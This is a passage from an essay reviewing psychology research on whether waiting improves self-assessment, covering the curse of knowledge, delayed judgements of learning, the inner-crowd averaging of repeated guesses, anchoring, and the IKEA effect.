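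People seem to leave out what is obvious to them. In experiments Keysar describes, people retelling a story about a stabbing were more likely to mention the weapon if it was an ice pick than if it was a knife, which a listener could guess. Apparently this wasn't for the listener's benefit, because they mentioned the ice pick just as often to listeners who already knew about it. If writers do the same, they will leave out whatever is obvious in their field, and it will still be obvious to them when they return.

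Some knowledge is more temporary. In a study that Keysar cites, medical experts answered a patient's plainly worded question in more technical language if they had just consulted a technical source. The terms were fresh in their minds, although the patient had never seen the source. A delay might help by letting the terms fade so that ordinary words came to mind more easily, but the experiment didn't test this.

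Even a stranger might not notice the problem. The Mandarin-speaking listeners in *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* thought they had picked the right meaning 85% of the time, almost twice their actual success rate. They didn't know what the speaker meant, so the curse of knowledge can't explain their confidence. Keysar and Henly's listeners were just as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood. People often settle on one meaning of an ambiguous sentence and carry on. The technician might read her own note a month later, conclude that the valve should be closed during filling, and think the note perfectly clear.

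### What the writer loses by forgetting

Psychologists often describe revision as comparing the message a writer intends with the effect the text will probably have on a reader. A writer who has just finished a draft knows her intended message very well but predicts the text's effect poorly. If forgetting helps her predict the effect, it does so by removing her knowledge of what she meant, which she also needs for the comparison.

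The technician may notice after a month that her note has two meanings, but she can't correct it unless she can work out which one she meant. If she guesses wrong, she will replace an ambiguous instruction with a clear but false one, which is worse because the ambiguous note might have prompted a colleague to ask. An AI reviewer that gets a piece of work without the original request has a similar problem, because it can't compare the work with what was asked for.

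This drawback varies with the text. The technician can recover her meaning by looking up the correct procedure, and a scientist can go back to her data. Someone revising a contract may have nothing to consult except the disputed clause. A reviewer who has forgotten the purpose of a text can also mistake a deliberate choice for a fault, for example by cutting a warning that the writer repeated because people kept ignoring it.

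A writer can avoid much of this problem by recording what she means while she still knows it. The technician could write "valve open to fill, closed to check" on a separate sheet. When she returned, she would read her original note, decide what to do from it alone, and only then look at the sheet. Reading the sheet first would bring back the knowledge that made the note seem clear.

### Feedback from a reader

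Asking someone else to read the text lets a writer make the same comparison without having to forget anything first. In a 1992 experiment, writers described figures, and readers tried to pick out the right figures from the descriptions. Half the writers then learned how well their readers had done. When the writers revised, those with this feedback improved their descriptions more than those without it.

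This is a better measure than a count of changes, because a description is clearer if more readers can use it to find the figure. The feedback showed the writers only how well their readers had chosen, not which words had caused the trouble. The writers without feedback presumably also waited between drafts while readers worked through the descriptions. If so, feedback helped in a way that the wait alone did not, although the experiment can't show whether the wait itself helped.

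In a second experiment, some writers received two rounds of feedback on their descriptions of one set of figures, and then all the writers described a new set. Those who had received feedback wrote better descriptions. So they had learned something about readers that they could use again, whereas forgetting what they meant in an old text would not obviously help them write the next one.

In later experiments by the same psychologists, writers also revised more successfully after doing the readers' task themselves, using other people's descriptions. This comes close to what a delay is supposed to achieve, because the writers experienced having only the words to go on. They didn't have to forget their own figures, so they could still tell whether a new description was right.

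The technician could check her note with a colleague in a minute. She should hand it to him and ask what he would do with the valve before telling him what she meant. If she explains first, he will know the intended meaning too, and may agree that the note is clear even when it isn't.

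## Judging one's own learning and performance after a delay

To decide which words to study again, a student revising for a vocabulary test has to predict how well she will remember each one. Psychologists call this prediction a judgement of learning. Researchers can check it more easily than a writer's verdict on an essay, because the test shows whether it was right and they don't have to plant errors or decide whether a revised paragraph is clearer.

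In 1991 the psychologists Thomas Nelson and John Dunlosky reported that people predict their own recall much more accurately if they wait a few minutes after studying. In these experiments, people study word pairs, such as "ocean–tree", for a few seconds each. They then see the first word, "ocean", and judge how likely they are to recall "tree" when they see "ocean" again on a later test. They judge some pairs immediately and others after a run of other pairs. The greater accuracy of the later predictions is called the delayed-judgement-of-learning effect. Weaver and Kelemen (1997), in *Judgments of Learning at Delays*, found the same effect and described the delayed predictions in the 1991 study as nearly perfectly accurate.

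### Scoring the predictions

Most of this research measures accuracy with gamma, a correlation that depends only on the rank order of the predictions. Suppose a student studies five pairs, predicts her chance of recalling each answer, and then takes the test.

| Word pair | Predicted chance of recall | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ocean–tree | 80% | recalled |
| artist–baker | 60% | recalled |
| wind–circle | 60% | forgotten |
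| moon–galaxy | 40% | recalled |
| throne–castle | 20% | forgotten |

Matching each recalled pair with each forgotten pair gives six comparisons. In four, she gave the recalled pair the higher prediction. In one, she got the order wrong, because she forgot "wind–circle" (60%) but recalled "moon–galaxy" (40%). The sixth is a tie, which doesn't count toward gamma.

gamma = (right order − wrong order) / (right order + wrong order) = (4 − 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6

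A gamma of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing, and −1 means her predictions were completely backwards. The AUROC for the same predictions is 0.75, because it counts the tie as half correct. Both measure discrimination.

In a 2003 experiment that closely followed Nelson and Dunlosky's method, students' predictions had an average gamma of .36 when made immediately and .76 when made after a delay. Rhodes and Tauber's 2011 meta-analysis of many such experiments found similar averages of .42 and .77, according to Hughes, Taylor and Thomas (2018), in *Study techniques differentially influence the delayed judgment-of-learning accuracy of adolescent children*. Leaving out ties, these averages mean that about 71% of the time when people judged immediately, and about 88% of the time when they waited a few minutes, they rated a pair they later recalled above one they forgot.

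Even someone with perfect knowledge of her own memory wouldn't usually get a gamma of 1. Spellman, Bloomfield and Bjork (2008), in *Measuring Memory and Metamemory*, imagine a person who has learned 60 pairs, ten at each of six levels, and who correctly predicts her chances of recall as 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%. Because recall is partly luck, she will on average remember two of the ten pairs she rated at 20% and forget two of the ten she rated at 80%. When each remembered pair is compared with each forgotten pair that had a different rating, the remembered pair has the higher rating in 760 comparisons and the lower in 60, which makes gamma about .85 (Spellman and colleagues give .84). If real people score higher than this, perhaps they know nearly all their pairs either very well or not at all. Otherwise something other than self-knowledge must be raising the score.

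### Better evidence or a changed memory

Nelson and Dunlosky propose that an immediate judgement relies on short-term memory. Just after studying "ocean–tree", a student still has "tree" in mind. Almost every pair seems well learned at that point, so she can't easily tell which ones she will remember later. After several minutes and many more pairs, "tree" has left her short-term memory. When she sees "ocean", she has to search her long-term memory, as she will in the test. If she finds the word, that is good evidence that she will remember it in the test.

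On this view, waiting gives the learner better evidence. People can't inspect the strength of a memory directly, so they infer it from clues. Koriat and Ma'ayan (2005) list several that psychologists have proposed, including how easily people took in an item, how familiar the prompt feels, and how much partial information about the answer comes to mind. Hughes and Thomas (2022) write in *When Memory and Metamemory Align* that the major theories all explain the effect by a shift from clues that are available only briefly to clues that last.

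Spellman and Bjork (1992) proposed a rival explanation in *When Predictions Create Reality*, which is that delayed judgements are accurate partly because making them affects what the student remembers. Most of Nelson and Dunlosky's participants said that they had silently tried to recall the answer before making a delayed judgement, and recalling something after an interval is also a good way to learn it. So if the student recalls "tree", she gives the pair a high rating and also strengthens her memory of it, but if she can't recall it, she gives a low rating and her memory stays weak.

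Spellman and colleagues simulated this process to show how it could make a poor judge look like a good one. Suppose the student has a 38% chance of recalling one pair and a 52% chance of recalling another. When she makes her judgements, she happens to recall the weaker pair but not the stronger one, so she rates the weaker pair at 72% and the stronger at 23%, the reverse of their true order. But in the simulation, successful recall halves the gap between a pair's chance of recall and 100%, which raises the weaker pair's chance of being recalled in the test to 69%.

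If she recalls only one of the two pairs in the test, it will now probably be the one she rated higher. She has about a 33% chance of recalling only that pair and a 16% chance of recalling only the other. Without the extra practice, those chances would have been 18% and 32%, and her mistake would usually have shown. The simulation shows that practice could inflate gamma, but the size of the effect depends on how much people actually learn from one silent recall.

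### Evidence for each explanation

The effect largely depends on hiding the answer. In a 1992 experiment, all 45 participants predicted their recall better after a delay when they saw only the prompt, but waiting made little or no difference when they saw the whole pair. A student who sees "ocean–tree" doesn't have to search for "tree", so she can't easily tell whether she would have found it. The answer is back in her short-term memory, as it was just after she studied the pair. Spellman and Bjork's explanation also predicts this result, because seeing the answers lets her restudy every pair, including those she couldn't have recalled.

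Two psychologists designed a more direct test in 2003. If delayed judgements predict recall well because people get extra practice only on the pairs they retrieve, then showing them the other pairs again should remove the advantage. They therefore showed students some pairs again for a second or two after the students had judged them, too late to influence the judgement. The table gives the average gammas from two of their experiments.

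| Experiment | Judgement | Pair not shown again | Pair shown again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 students | Delayed, answer visible | .43 | .46 |
| 72 students | Delayed, prompt only | .72 | .39 |
| 40 students | Immediate, prompt only | .36 | .43 |
| 40 students | Delayed, prompt only | .76 | .53 |

Students showed the usual effect when they did not see the pairs again. When they did see them again, delayed judgements of the prompt alone did not differ statistically significantly from the comparison judgements. Seeing the pairs again helped students recall those they had rated low, but did not reliably change their recall of those they had rated high, which they had presumably already retrieved. Spellman and Bjork's explanation predicts this pattern, and the experimenters concluded that delaying a judgement affects people's memory rather than their knowledge of it.

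This conclusion seems too strong. Suppose a student says she won't remember the French word for "owl", and someone then tells her what it is. If she gets it right on the test, her prediction was wrong, though she may have judged her memory correctly when she made it. Seeing a forgotten pair again would lower gamma in this way even if the delayed judgement was accurate and silent recall taught her nothing. The experiments show that the high gammas depend on forgotten pairs staying forgotten, but not that practice creates the whole effect.

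Recall data also limit how much the practice explanation can account for. If silent recall greatly strengthened some memories and left the rest unchanged, people should remember more after delayed judgements than after immediate ones. *The effect of delayed judgments of learning on retention* (Tekin and Roediger, 2021) reports that Rhodes and Tauber found almost no such benefit when people saw only the prompt, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. When the answer was also visible, delay improved memory substantially, by 0.70 standard deviations, even though it does little for the accuracy of judgements in that condition.

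Immediate judgements are an awkward baseline, however, because making them can also improve memory. Tekin and Roediger therefore compared delayed judgements with studying the pairs again and with trying to type the answer. In their first experiment, with 164 students and a test two days later, recall after delayed judgements made from the prompt alone did not differ reliably from recall after either of the other two activities. In two further experiments, people remembered less after delayed judgements than after typing answers. They also responded faster when they only had to make a judgement, which suggests that they often gave up before really trying to recall the word. This somewhat weakens both explanations, which assume that people try to retrieve the answer.

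In *How Shall We Explain the Delayed-Judgment-Of-Learning Effect?* (1992), Nelson and Dunlosky replied that Spellman and Bjork's account did not explain three kinds of data, and that one replicated finding contradicted its core assumption. But later experiments make it hard to dismiss practice altogether. Both explanations are probably partly right, because a successful search can give the student accurate information about her memory and also strengthen it.

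Some of the improvement might also come from how people use the rating scale. Weaver and Kelemen noted that immediate judgements tend to fall in the middle of the scale, while more than half of delayed judgements are near the ends. They used computer simulations to check whether this shift alone could produce the effect. Spellman and colleagues interpret the simulations as showing that the shift accounts for some of the improvement, while other researchers describe its contribution as negligible.

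The student may not care which explanation is right, since either way she ends up with a better guide to what she will remember. It matters a good deal to a writer, because rating a paragraph highly doesn't improve it, whereas retrieving a word can help the student remember it and so make her high rating accurate. Only the part of the effect that comes from better evidence could carry over to judging finished work.

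### When a delay leaves predictions inaccurate

Some misleading clues still affect people's predictions about their memory after a delay. For example, people expect to remember words in large print better than words in small print, although print size makes very little difference to memory. *Do delayed judgements of learning reduce metamemory illusions?* is a meta-analysis of 28 experiments on this illusion. Delaying the predictions reduced the effect of print size on them but did not eliminate it. The benefit was even less clear when people chose what to study again, the decision the predictions are supposed to improve.

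Delayed judgements are also less reliable when people can retrieve little. Hughes and colleagues had 85 pupils aged 11 and 12 learn 16 word pairs, then judge their learning after a five-minute drawing task. Among pupils who had simply read each pair twice, for one second each time, gamma averaged only .16. Those who had practised recalling the answers, with feedback, predicted their results more accurately. In later experiments, Hughes and Thomas had university students make their judgements after 48 hours, and found that predictions were more accurate when the students could retrieve more of the answers. By the same reasoning, a very long wait could be useless. If the student has forgotten all the words, she can't tell from failing to recall them which ones she nearly knew.

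The children's low scores may partly reflect the test, which was multiple choice with four options. A pupil who rightly says that she doesn't know an answer still has a 25% chance of guessing it, and a lucky guess counts against her prediction. Waiting does still help on tests where people recognise an answer instead of recalling it. In *Delaying Students' Metacognitive Monitoring Improves Their Accuracy in Predicting Their Recognition Performance*, Thiede and Dunlosky found that delayed judgements predicted the results of such tests better than immediate ones, although people predicted recognition less accurately than recall.

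### Summaries and keywords written after a delay

Students often have to judge whether they have understood a chapter, which is harder than judging whether they know a word. Keith Thiede and his colleagues had people read several texts, write a summary or a few keywords for each, rate their comprehension and then take a test. The ratings matched the test results better when people wrote the summaries or keywords after a delay rather than straight after reading.

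The likely reason resembles Nelson and Dunlosky's explanation for word pairs. Someone who has just read a chapter on the causes of a war can repeat several of its phrases without understanding how they fit together. She can write a summary easily, so she thinks she has understood the chapter. Once she has forgotten the phrases, she has to reconstruct the argument from what she understood, and she will notice if she can't say why one event led to another. Rereading the chapter before writing the summary would spoil this check, just as showing "tree" spoils the judgement about "ocean".

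A more accurate judgement of her own learning helps a student only if she acts on it. *Delayed Metacomprehension Judgments Do Not Directly Improve Learning from Texts* reports that making the judgement later doesn't itself produce more learning, so she still has to go back and study any chapter she summarised badly. The result also makes practice a less likely explanation for the accuracy of delayed judgements about texts, where people would have to recall a whole chain of ideas rather than a single word.

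A writer can't use this method so easily on her own essay. If she summarises its argument well from memory after a week away from it, she has shown that she remembers what she meant, but the essay may still leave out a step. The summary would be useful if she compared it with the essay and looked for anything that appears only in the summary. Even then, she might read the missing step into the essay, as the technician did with her note about the valve.

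### Estimating how well one has done

People can't always tell when they have done a task badly. Hargis, Yue and colleagues (2016), in *Metacognition and proofreading*, asked 31 students and 31 older adults to proofread two short passages, each with 16 errors, in three minutes per passage. Participants expected to find 65% of the errors. Afterwards they thought they had found 66%, but they had found 53%.

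Doing the task gave participants almost no sense of how well they had done it. They were still overconfident on the second passage, and the older adults, whose average age was 78, estimated their results about as accurately as the students did. Estimating the percentage of errors caught is hard because a proofreader knows how many she has circled but not how many she has missed.

Hargis and colleagues tested people on passages by other writers and asked for estimates immediately, so their results don't show whether waiting would have helped. It may not have. A student who can't recall "tree" knows that she can't, and lowers her prediction. A proofreader who reads "form" as "from" doesn't notice that she has missed an error, either at the time or a week later. If she proofreads the passage again and finds three more errors, she has evidence that her first estimate was too high, but that evidence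 comes from the second reading, which she could have done on the same day.

Rereading one's own finished text also resembles the condition in which the answer is visible, because the writer sees every sentence again and doesn't have to retrieve anything. The memory experiments are good evidence that delay can improve people's judgements of what they will remember or have understood, but they provide no direct evidence that people find more faults in a finished piece of work after waiting. The experiments on proofreading one's own essays are closer to that question, although their results are much less consistent.

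Professional work adds a further complication because a delayed review often brings new information. A surgeon who rates her operation as she leaves the theatre relies on memory. If she rates it again a month later from a video, she may notice a clumsy knot because of the delay or because she can now watch her hands. To separate the two effects, experimenters would have to assign some surgeons to watch the video the same day and others a month later, then compare both sets of ratings with those of independent surgeons. A radiologist rereading her own scans sees the same images both times, so the comparison is cleaner, but someone would still need a biopsy result or the patient's later history to know which reading was right.

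## Anchoring and independent error: a second estimate weeks later

A second reading helps less when it repeats the errors of the first. Suppose a radiologist reads the same X-rays in June and July and misses 20% of fractures each time. She will miss only 4% of fractures in both readings (20% of 20%) if her errors are independent, but 20% if she misses the same fractures each time. Real readings probably fall somewhere in between.

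A delay might reduce the overlap, because by July she no longer remembers deciding that a particular scan was normal. Waiting would then be worthwhile even if she were no better at reading scans in July than in June.

Psychologists have mostly tested this idea with numerical guesses, which have a measurable error and are easy to combine. A typical question is what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Suppose the answer is 32% and someone guesses 40%. If her second guess is 44%, the average of the two is 42%, which is worse than her first guess. If her second guess is 20%, the average is 30%, which is much better. Both second guesses are off by 12 points, but only the 20% guess errs in the opposite direction from her first.

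Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, work out when averaging helps. In this example, the average beats the first guess whenever the second guess falls between 8% and 40%. A second guess on the opposite side of the truth from the first can be almost three times as far off and still help. If it falls on the same side, it has to be closer to the truth than the first.

### The averaging formula

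Over many questions, the gain depends on the error correlation, r. Suppose the two guesses are equally accurate and unbiased, so that their errors, e₁ and e₂, average out to zero. Call the average squared error of a single guess s². The error of the combined guess is (e₁ + e₂) / 2, and its square is

(e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂) / 4

On average, e₁² and e₂² are each s², and e₁e₂ is r × s², which is what a correlation of r means when both errors have the same spread. So

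squared error of the combined guess = (s² + s² + 2rs²) / 4 = s² × (1 + r) / 2

If r is 1, the second guess repeats the first one's errors exactly, and averaging achieves nothing. At r = 0.8, the combined guess has 90% of the squared error of a single guess. At r = 0.5 it has 75%, and at r = 0 it has half. The typical error shrinks less than the squared error does, falling by only about 13% at r = 0.5. The formula also applies to two people, or to two AI reviewers whose errors overlap.

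### Two guesses, three weeks apart

Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked people eight questions like the one about airports, then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess at each. One group gave it immediately and the other three weeks later. Averaging the two guesses cut the error by 2.5 to 10.4% in the first group and by 11.6 to 20.4% in the second (95% confidence intervals). Vul and Pashler reasoned that the delay had weakened the anchoring effect of the first guess and so made the second more independent.

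In *Measuring the crowd within again*, Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with Belgian students after preregistering their methods and analyses. They also calculated the errors for the original data. The table gives the average squared errors from both studies.

| Study and timing of second guess | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
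| Vul and Pashler, at once | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks later | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues, at once | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks later | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 |

(A squared error of 555 corresponds to being about 24 percentage points off.)

In all four groups the second guess was worse than the first, even among people who had waited three weeks, so replacing the first answer with the second would have reduced accuracy on average. Accuracy improved only when the two were combined. This counts against the usual advice about fresh eyes, which is to trust the later verdict.

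The replication confirmed that averaging helps, but not that delay adds to the benefit. Averaging the two guesses reduced the squared error, compared with the first guess alone, by 50 when the second guess came three weeks later and by 48 when it came immediately (p = .858). A Bayesian analysis put the evidence at about 13 to 1 in favour of no difference.

However, the gain looks different when one compares the average with both guesses instead of only the first. In the replication, the students who guessed again at once had a mean error of 602 across their two guesses, and averaging brought it down to 541, a gain of 10%. For the students who waited, it fell from 553 to 467, a gain of 16%. The same calculation for Vul and Pashler's data gives 15% and 22%. This version of the gain depends only on how far apart a person's two guesses are, because

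((e₁ + e₂) / 2)² = (e₁² + e₂²) / 2 − (e₁ − e₂)² / 4

In both studies, people's two guesses were further apart after three weeks. In the replication, though, the delayed second guesses were so much worse than the first ones that averaging the two improved no more on the first guess than it did without the delay. Steegen and colleagues also compared the average with the second guess alone, and there the delayed group gained significantly more. They had not planned that comparison, and they call the evidence on delay mixed.

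The groups in the replication also differed in ways unrelated to delay. The students who guessed twice in one sitting took part in a laboratory for course credit, while the others took part online for a chance to win cinema tickets. The analysis included only those in the online group who returned for the second session. The delayed group was already more accurate on its first guesses. Random assignment would have made the comparison much easier to interpret.

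### Pearls in a champagne glass

A much larger set of guesses comes from Holland Casino, a Dutch casino chain. In the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, it invited visitors to estimate how many small objects were in a large transparent container shaped like a champagne glass. In the first year, the container held 12,564 imitation pearls. Whoever came closest won or shared €100,000. Many people entered more than once, some on the same day and others weeks apart.

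van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed all 1.2 million guesses. They worked with logarithms, since people who guess large numbers tend to be wrong by a factor rather than by a fixed amount. About 60,000 people a year guessed at least twice. When they made their first two guesses at the same time, the correlation between them was above 0.8. It fell as the interval grew, and levelled off at about 0.5 after several weeks.

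The gain from averaging rose accordingly, from 16–18% for simultaneous guesses to about 30% for guesses more than five weeks apart. The two guesses also fell on opposite sides of the truth more often, in over 25% of cases after several weeks compared with about 15% when people made both at once. The pattern was the same in all three years, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The formula predicts smaller gains, of 10% at a correlation of 0.8 and 25% at 0.5. This doesn't contradict the reported gains, because van Dolder and van den Assem calculated a percentage gain for each person and then averaged the percentages. Suppose one player's errors are +1 and −1, and another's are +10 and +8. Averaging each player's guesses removes all of the first player's squared error and about 1% of the second's, so the mean gain is about 51%. Adding up both players' squared errors before comparing them gives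 a reduction of only about 2%. People who were already close to the truth can therefore raise the mean gain a lot while removing little error. The formula also assumes that guesses are unbiased as a group, but the casino guesses were biased.

A more serious problem is that people chose their own delays. Someone who returns to a casino after five weeks may differ from someone who fills in five entries at a terminal and leaves. The returning visitor has also had time to discuss the glass with others. Second guesses at the casino were on average better than first ones, unlike those in the laboratory, so some people probably learned something in between. Campbell and Stanley called such outside events "history", and they could lower the correlation without any forgetting.

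The bias could also run the other way. When the closest guess wins a large prize, a player with several entries has a reason to spread her guesses out. That would make simultaneous guesses less alike, and the benefit of waiting would look smaller than it is.

### What waiting can't average out

The casino guesses can also show how far a person could get by guessing again and again. van Dolder and van den Assem divide the error of each guess into three parts:

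error = shared bias + personal bias + momentary noise

Shared bias is the error everyone has in common, for example because the shape of the glass makes it look emptier than it is. Personal bias is one person's steady tendency to guess higher or lower than other people. Momentary noise is whatever makes the same person give different answers on different occasions.

Let m be the shared bias, B the variance of personal bias across people, and N the variance of the noise. If one person makes k guesses and averages them, only the noise shrinks, and the expected squared error is

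m² + B + N/k

If T different people make one guess each, their personal biases partly cancel out as well:

m² + (B + N)/T

With an endless series of guesses from one person, N/k disappears and m² + B remains. To find how many people would do equally well, set the two errors equal:

m² + B = m² + (B + N)/T, so T = (B + N)/B = 1 + N/B

After removing the effect of learning, van Dolder and van den Assem put this number at between 1.46 and 1.57. An endless series of guesses from one person is therefore worth about as much as single guesses from one and a half people. This implies that personal bias has about twice the variance of noise. The table illustrates this with an assumed noise variance of 1, personal-bias variance of 2 and squared shared bias of 1.

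| Guesses averaged | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| One guess by one person | 4 |
| Two guesses by the same person | 3.5 |
| Endless guesses by the same person | 3 |
| One guess each by two people | 2.5 |
| One guess each by endless people | 1 |

The figure of 1.5 understates what a person could achieve by waiting between guesses, because it includes many guesses made close together. Someone inclined to guess high at noon will probably still be inclined to at one o'clock, and a model that assumes fresh noise in every guess will classify this temporary tendency as personal bias. In a second version of the model, van Dolder and van den Assem let the tendency fade with time and estimate that it halves about every eight days. At that rate, roughly 92% of it would remain after one night and 16% after three weeks, so sleeping on a guess would do little to make the next one independent.

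Even with unlimited time between guesses, the number of people, T, rises only to between 1.75 and 1.99. This fits the correlations, since T also equals 1/r in the model, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 2. When time is short, guessing repeatedly can be better than waiting, since averaging five guesses made within a day or so was at least roughly as good as averaging two made more than six days apart.

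Delay lets a person average out more of her random error, but it does not remove her personal bias. For example, a player who underestimates how tightly pearls pack together will do so again next month.

The same reasoning should apply to scores for written work, although none of these experiments tested it. If a writer scores her paragraphs today and again in a month, averaging the two sets of scores should remove some of the noise and help her tell stronger paragraphs from weaker ones. But averaging won't remove leniency she shows both times, or correct the ranking if she overrates a favourite paragraph both times.

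Experts may gain the least from averaging their own repeated guesses. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, displayed 50 to 100 asterisks for two seconds and asked people how many there were. Untrained people improved their accuracy by averaging their guesses. In a second experiment, people first did 12 practice rounds with feedback, which cut the squared error of their first guesses to about a fifth. Their guesses then varied so little that averaging them didn't improve accuracy further.

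Averaging across different people still helped after the training. Fiechter and Kornell estimate that the average of unlimited guesses by one trained person would typically be off by about 14%, compared with about 5% for the average of guesses by an unlimited number of trained people. The training was only twelve rounds of counting asterisks, so this is weak evidence about experts such as radiologists. But an expert who gives the same answer every time can easily take her consistency as a sign that she is right, when she may only be repeating a personal bias.

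### A different second guess without waiting

If the aim is a second guess with different errors, there may be quicker ways to get one than waiting three weeks. Herzog and Hertwig tried asking people to argue against themselves. Students at the University of Basel estimated the dates of 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity, and then estimated them again. One group simply made another estimate. The other group followed four steps:

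1. Assume that the first estimate is wrong.
2. Think of reasons why it might be.
3. Consider whether those reasons suggest that it was too high or too low.
4. Make a new estimate on that basis.

By Herzog and Hertwig's measure, averaging a student's two estimates improved accuracy by 4.1% in the group that argued against itself and by 0.3% in the group that just repeated the task. Averaging a student's first estimate with one from another student, chosen at random, improved it by 7.1%. So arguing against oneself seemed to give about half the benefit of a second person's estimate, and it took minutes instead of weeks.

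This result depends heavily on how one measures improvement. White and Antonakis reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments* and pointed out that students who merely repeated the task gave the same date about 20% of the time, compared with under 1% in the other group. Herzog and Hertwig had taken the median improvement across each student's 40 answers. Suppose the average of a student's two estimates is better than her first estimate on 17 questions, worse on 15 and unchanged on 8. Her median improvement is zero, even if the 17 improvements are large and the 15 losses small. More than half of the students who merely repeated the task had a median improvement of zero.

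White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging. By this measure both groups improved by 5.1 years, so the special instructions showed no advantage. They also showed none on any other measure the paper tried that compared two medians, but every measure that took the median of the improvements favoured them.

Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, conceded that the advantage depends on the measure but defended their own. They argued that people are reluctant to change their answers and that the instructions were meant to overcome this reluctance. That is a fair description of what the instructions did, but someone who wants more accurate dates will care more about the 5.1 years, and by that measure thinking up reasons was unnecessary.

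The third step may even do harm. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2021) reports nine experiments with 8,465 participants, most of whom estimated what percentage of people had some preference or habit. Everyone saw their first guess again and had to make a different one. Before doing so, half of them had to say whether the true figure was higher or lower than their first guess. In one laboratory experiment, the average of the two guesses beat the first guess 55% of the time without this question and 49% with it.

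Gaertig and Simmons attribute the harm to the direction in which people revised their guesses. Most of the true figures were fairly close to 50%, and about three-quarters of first guesses were too far from it. A person who guesses 70% and then thinks about the problem afresh will often guess closer to 50% the second time, which is usually an improvement. If she has to decide whether 70% is too high or too low, she starts from 70% and is more likely to move further from 50%, say to 75%.

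People's first guesses about extreme quantities tend to be too moderate, so their estimates should move further out. One question, for example, asked what share of participants owned a television, and the answer was 95%. In the sixth experiment, the extra question raised the average's success rate from 53% to 58% when the true figure was extreme, but lowered it from 51% to 48% when the figure was moderate.

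The question also made people's two guesses more alike. In another experiment, Gaertig and Simmons asked some people whether the true figure was above or below 50%, instead of above or below their first guess. This made their two guesses more alike to a similar degree, but the average still beat the first guess as often as it did without any question. Correlation therefore doesn't fully explain the harm, at least as a measure of how similar a person's guesses are across questions. These experiments don't directly refute Herzog and Hertwig, whose participants thought about the direction only after listing reasons and did not have to commit to an answer.

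People also have to average their estimates, and they seldom do so unprompted. In one experiment, students in Barcelona saw their two earlier guesses and then gave a third and final answer. Only a small minority consistently averaged. Over 30% of the final answers lay outside the range of the first two, and the final answers were not significantly more accurate than the first guesses. Averaging would have helped the students on questions about dates and percentages, but not on questions such as the distance from Barcelona to Hamburg.

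### Whether anchors weaken with time

Vul and Pashler's explanation assumes that the first answer influences people less as the weeks pass. Experiments on anchoring test something close to this, usually with a number supplied by the experimenter. In the classic demonstration, published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether African countries made up a higher or lower percentage of the United Nations than the number it showed. People who saw 10 then gave a median estimate of 25%, and those who saw 65 gave 45%.

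Two experiments with general-knowledge questions found that the anchoring effect was still present after a week. In Mussweiler's *The durability of anchoring effects* (2001), it was as strong as it had been at first, while Blankenship and colleagues reported in 2008 that it had become smaller. A three-minute wait probably makes little difference, although the evidence is thin. In *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect*, Killingsworth and Izbiky had some of their 176 participants watch a comedy sketch between seeing figures for melting glaciers and making an estimate. The delay had no significant effect, but they calculated that they would have needed 1,844 participants to reliably detect an effect of the size they observed.

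*Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments* (Yoon and Fong, 2019) reports the longest test, which concerns prices. Students drew a random number between 0 and 99 and said whether they would buy each of six items, including a cordless mouse and an art book, for that many dollars. They then named the most they would pay. A few students, chosen by lot, had to go through with one of their decisions, which gave them all a reason to answer honestly. In a pilot study, each extra dollar in the random price raised students' immediate offers by about 20 cents.

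In the main experiment, 150 students named their prices again either four or eight weeks later. The effect of the random number weakened, mostly early on, then levelled off and was still present after eight weeks. The casino correlations also fell for some weeks and then levelled off well above zero.

Yoon and Fong ran a second experiment to test whether the students had remembered their first offers and wanted to be consistent. Some students named no price until a week after they had seen the random number, and it influenced them as strongly as it influenced students who had named a price on the first day. An anchor can apparently still influence people who have forgotten it or never stated an answer based on it.

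One explanation is that a person who considers whether a mouse is worth $80 thinks of reasons why it might be. Even if she forgets the $80, she still believes the mouse is rather good. If something similar happens in reviewing, a writer who decided that a paragraph was sound could forget that verdict within a month and still find the reasons for it convincing. She would then approve the paragraph again and feel that she had judged it independently.

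A person's own first answer differs from a random price because it reflects what she knows and she may be attached to it. The casino data can't isolate that answer's effect on her second guess, because a lasting anchor and a personal bias would both make the two guesses similar, however long she waits. To separate these explanations, experimenters could show people a random number, have only some of them guess right away, and measure how strongly the number still affected everyone's guesses weeks later.

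How someone reached the first verdict may matter as much as how long ago they reached it. In Blankenship and colleagues' experiments, an anchor's effect did not last a week if people were busy with another task when they saw it. A writer who glanced at a paragraph and thought it was fine may therefore return to it with a more open mind than one who spent ten minutes working out why it was fine.

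## Investment in one's own work and whether it fades

A writer may approve a weak paragraph when she drafts it, and again when she reviews it, because it is hers. Quintilian expected this attachment to cool while the work was set aside. If it does, waiting could help even a writer who still remembers every word and what she meant by it.

"Investment" covers several things that need not go together. A man who builds a bookcase may overrate it, keep repairing it when a new one would be cheaper, or insist that the floor is uneven when a visitor says the bookcase leans. Overrating the bookcase and explaining away its lean are errors of judgement, and either would spoil a review. Continuing to repair it is a decision about what to do next, which he could make while knowing exactly how bad the bookcase is.

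### Valuing what one made

In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) had people bid real money for things they had just made. In most of the experiments, a participant named the most she would pay, and the experimenters then drew a random price. If she had bid at least that much, she bought the object at the drawn price. She did best by bidding what the object was worth to her, because a lower bid could lose her something she wanted and a higher one could make her overpay.

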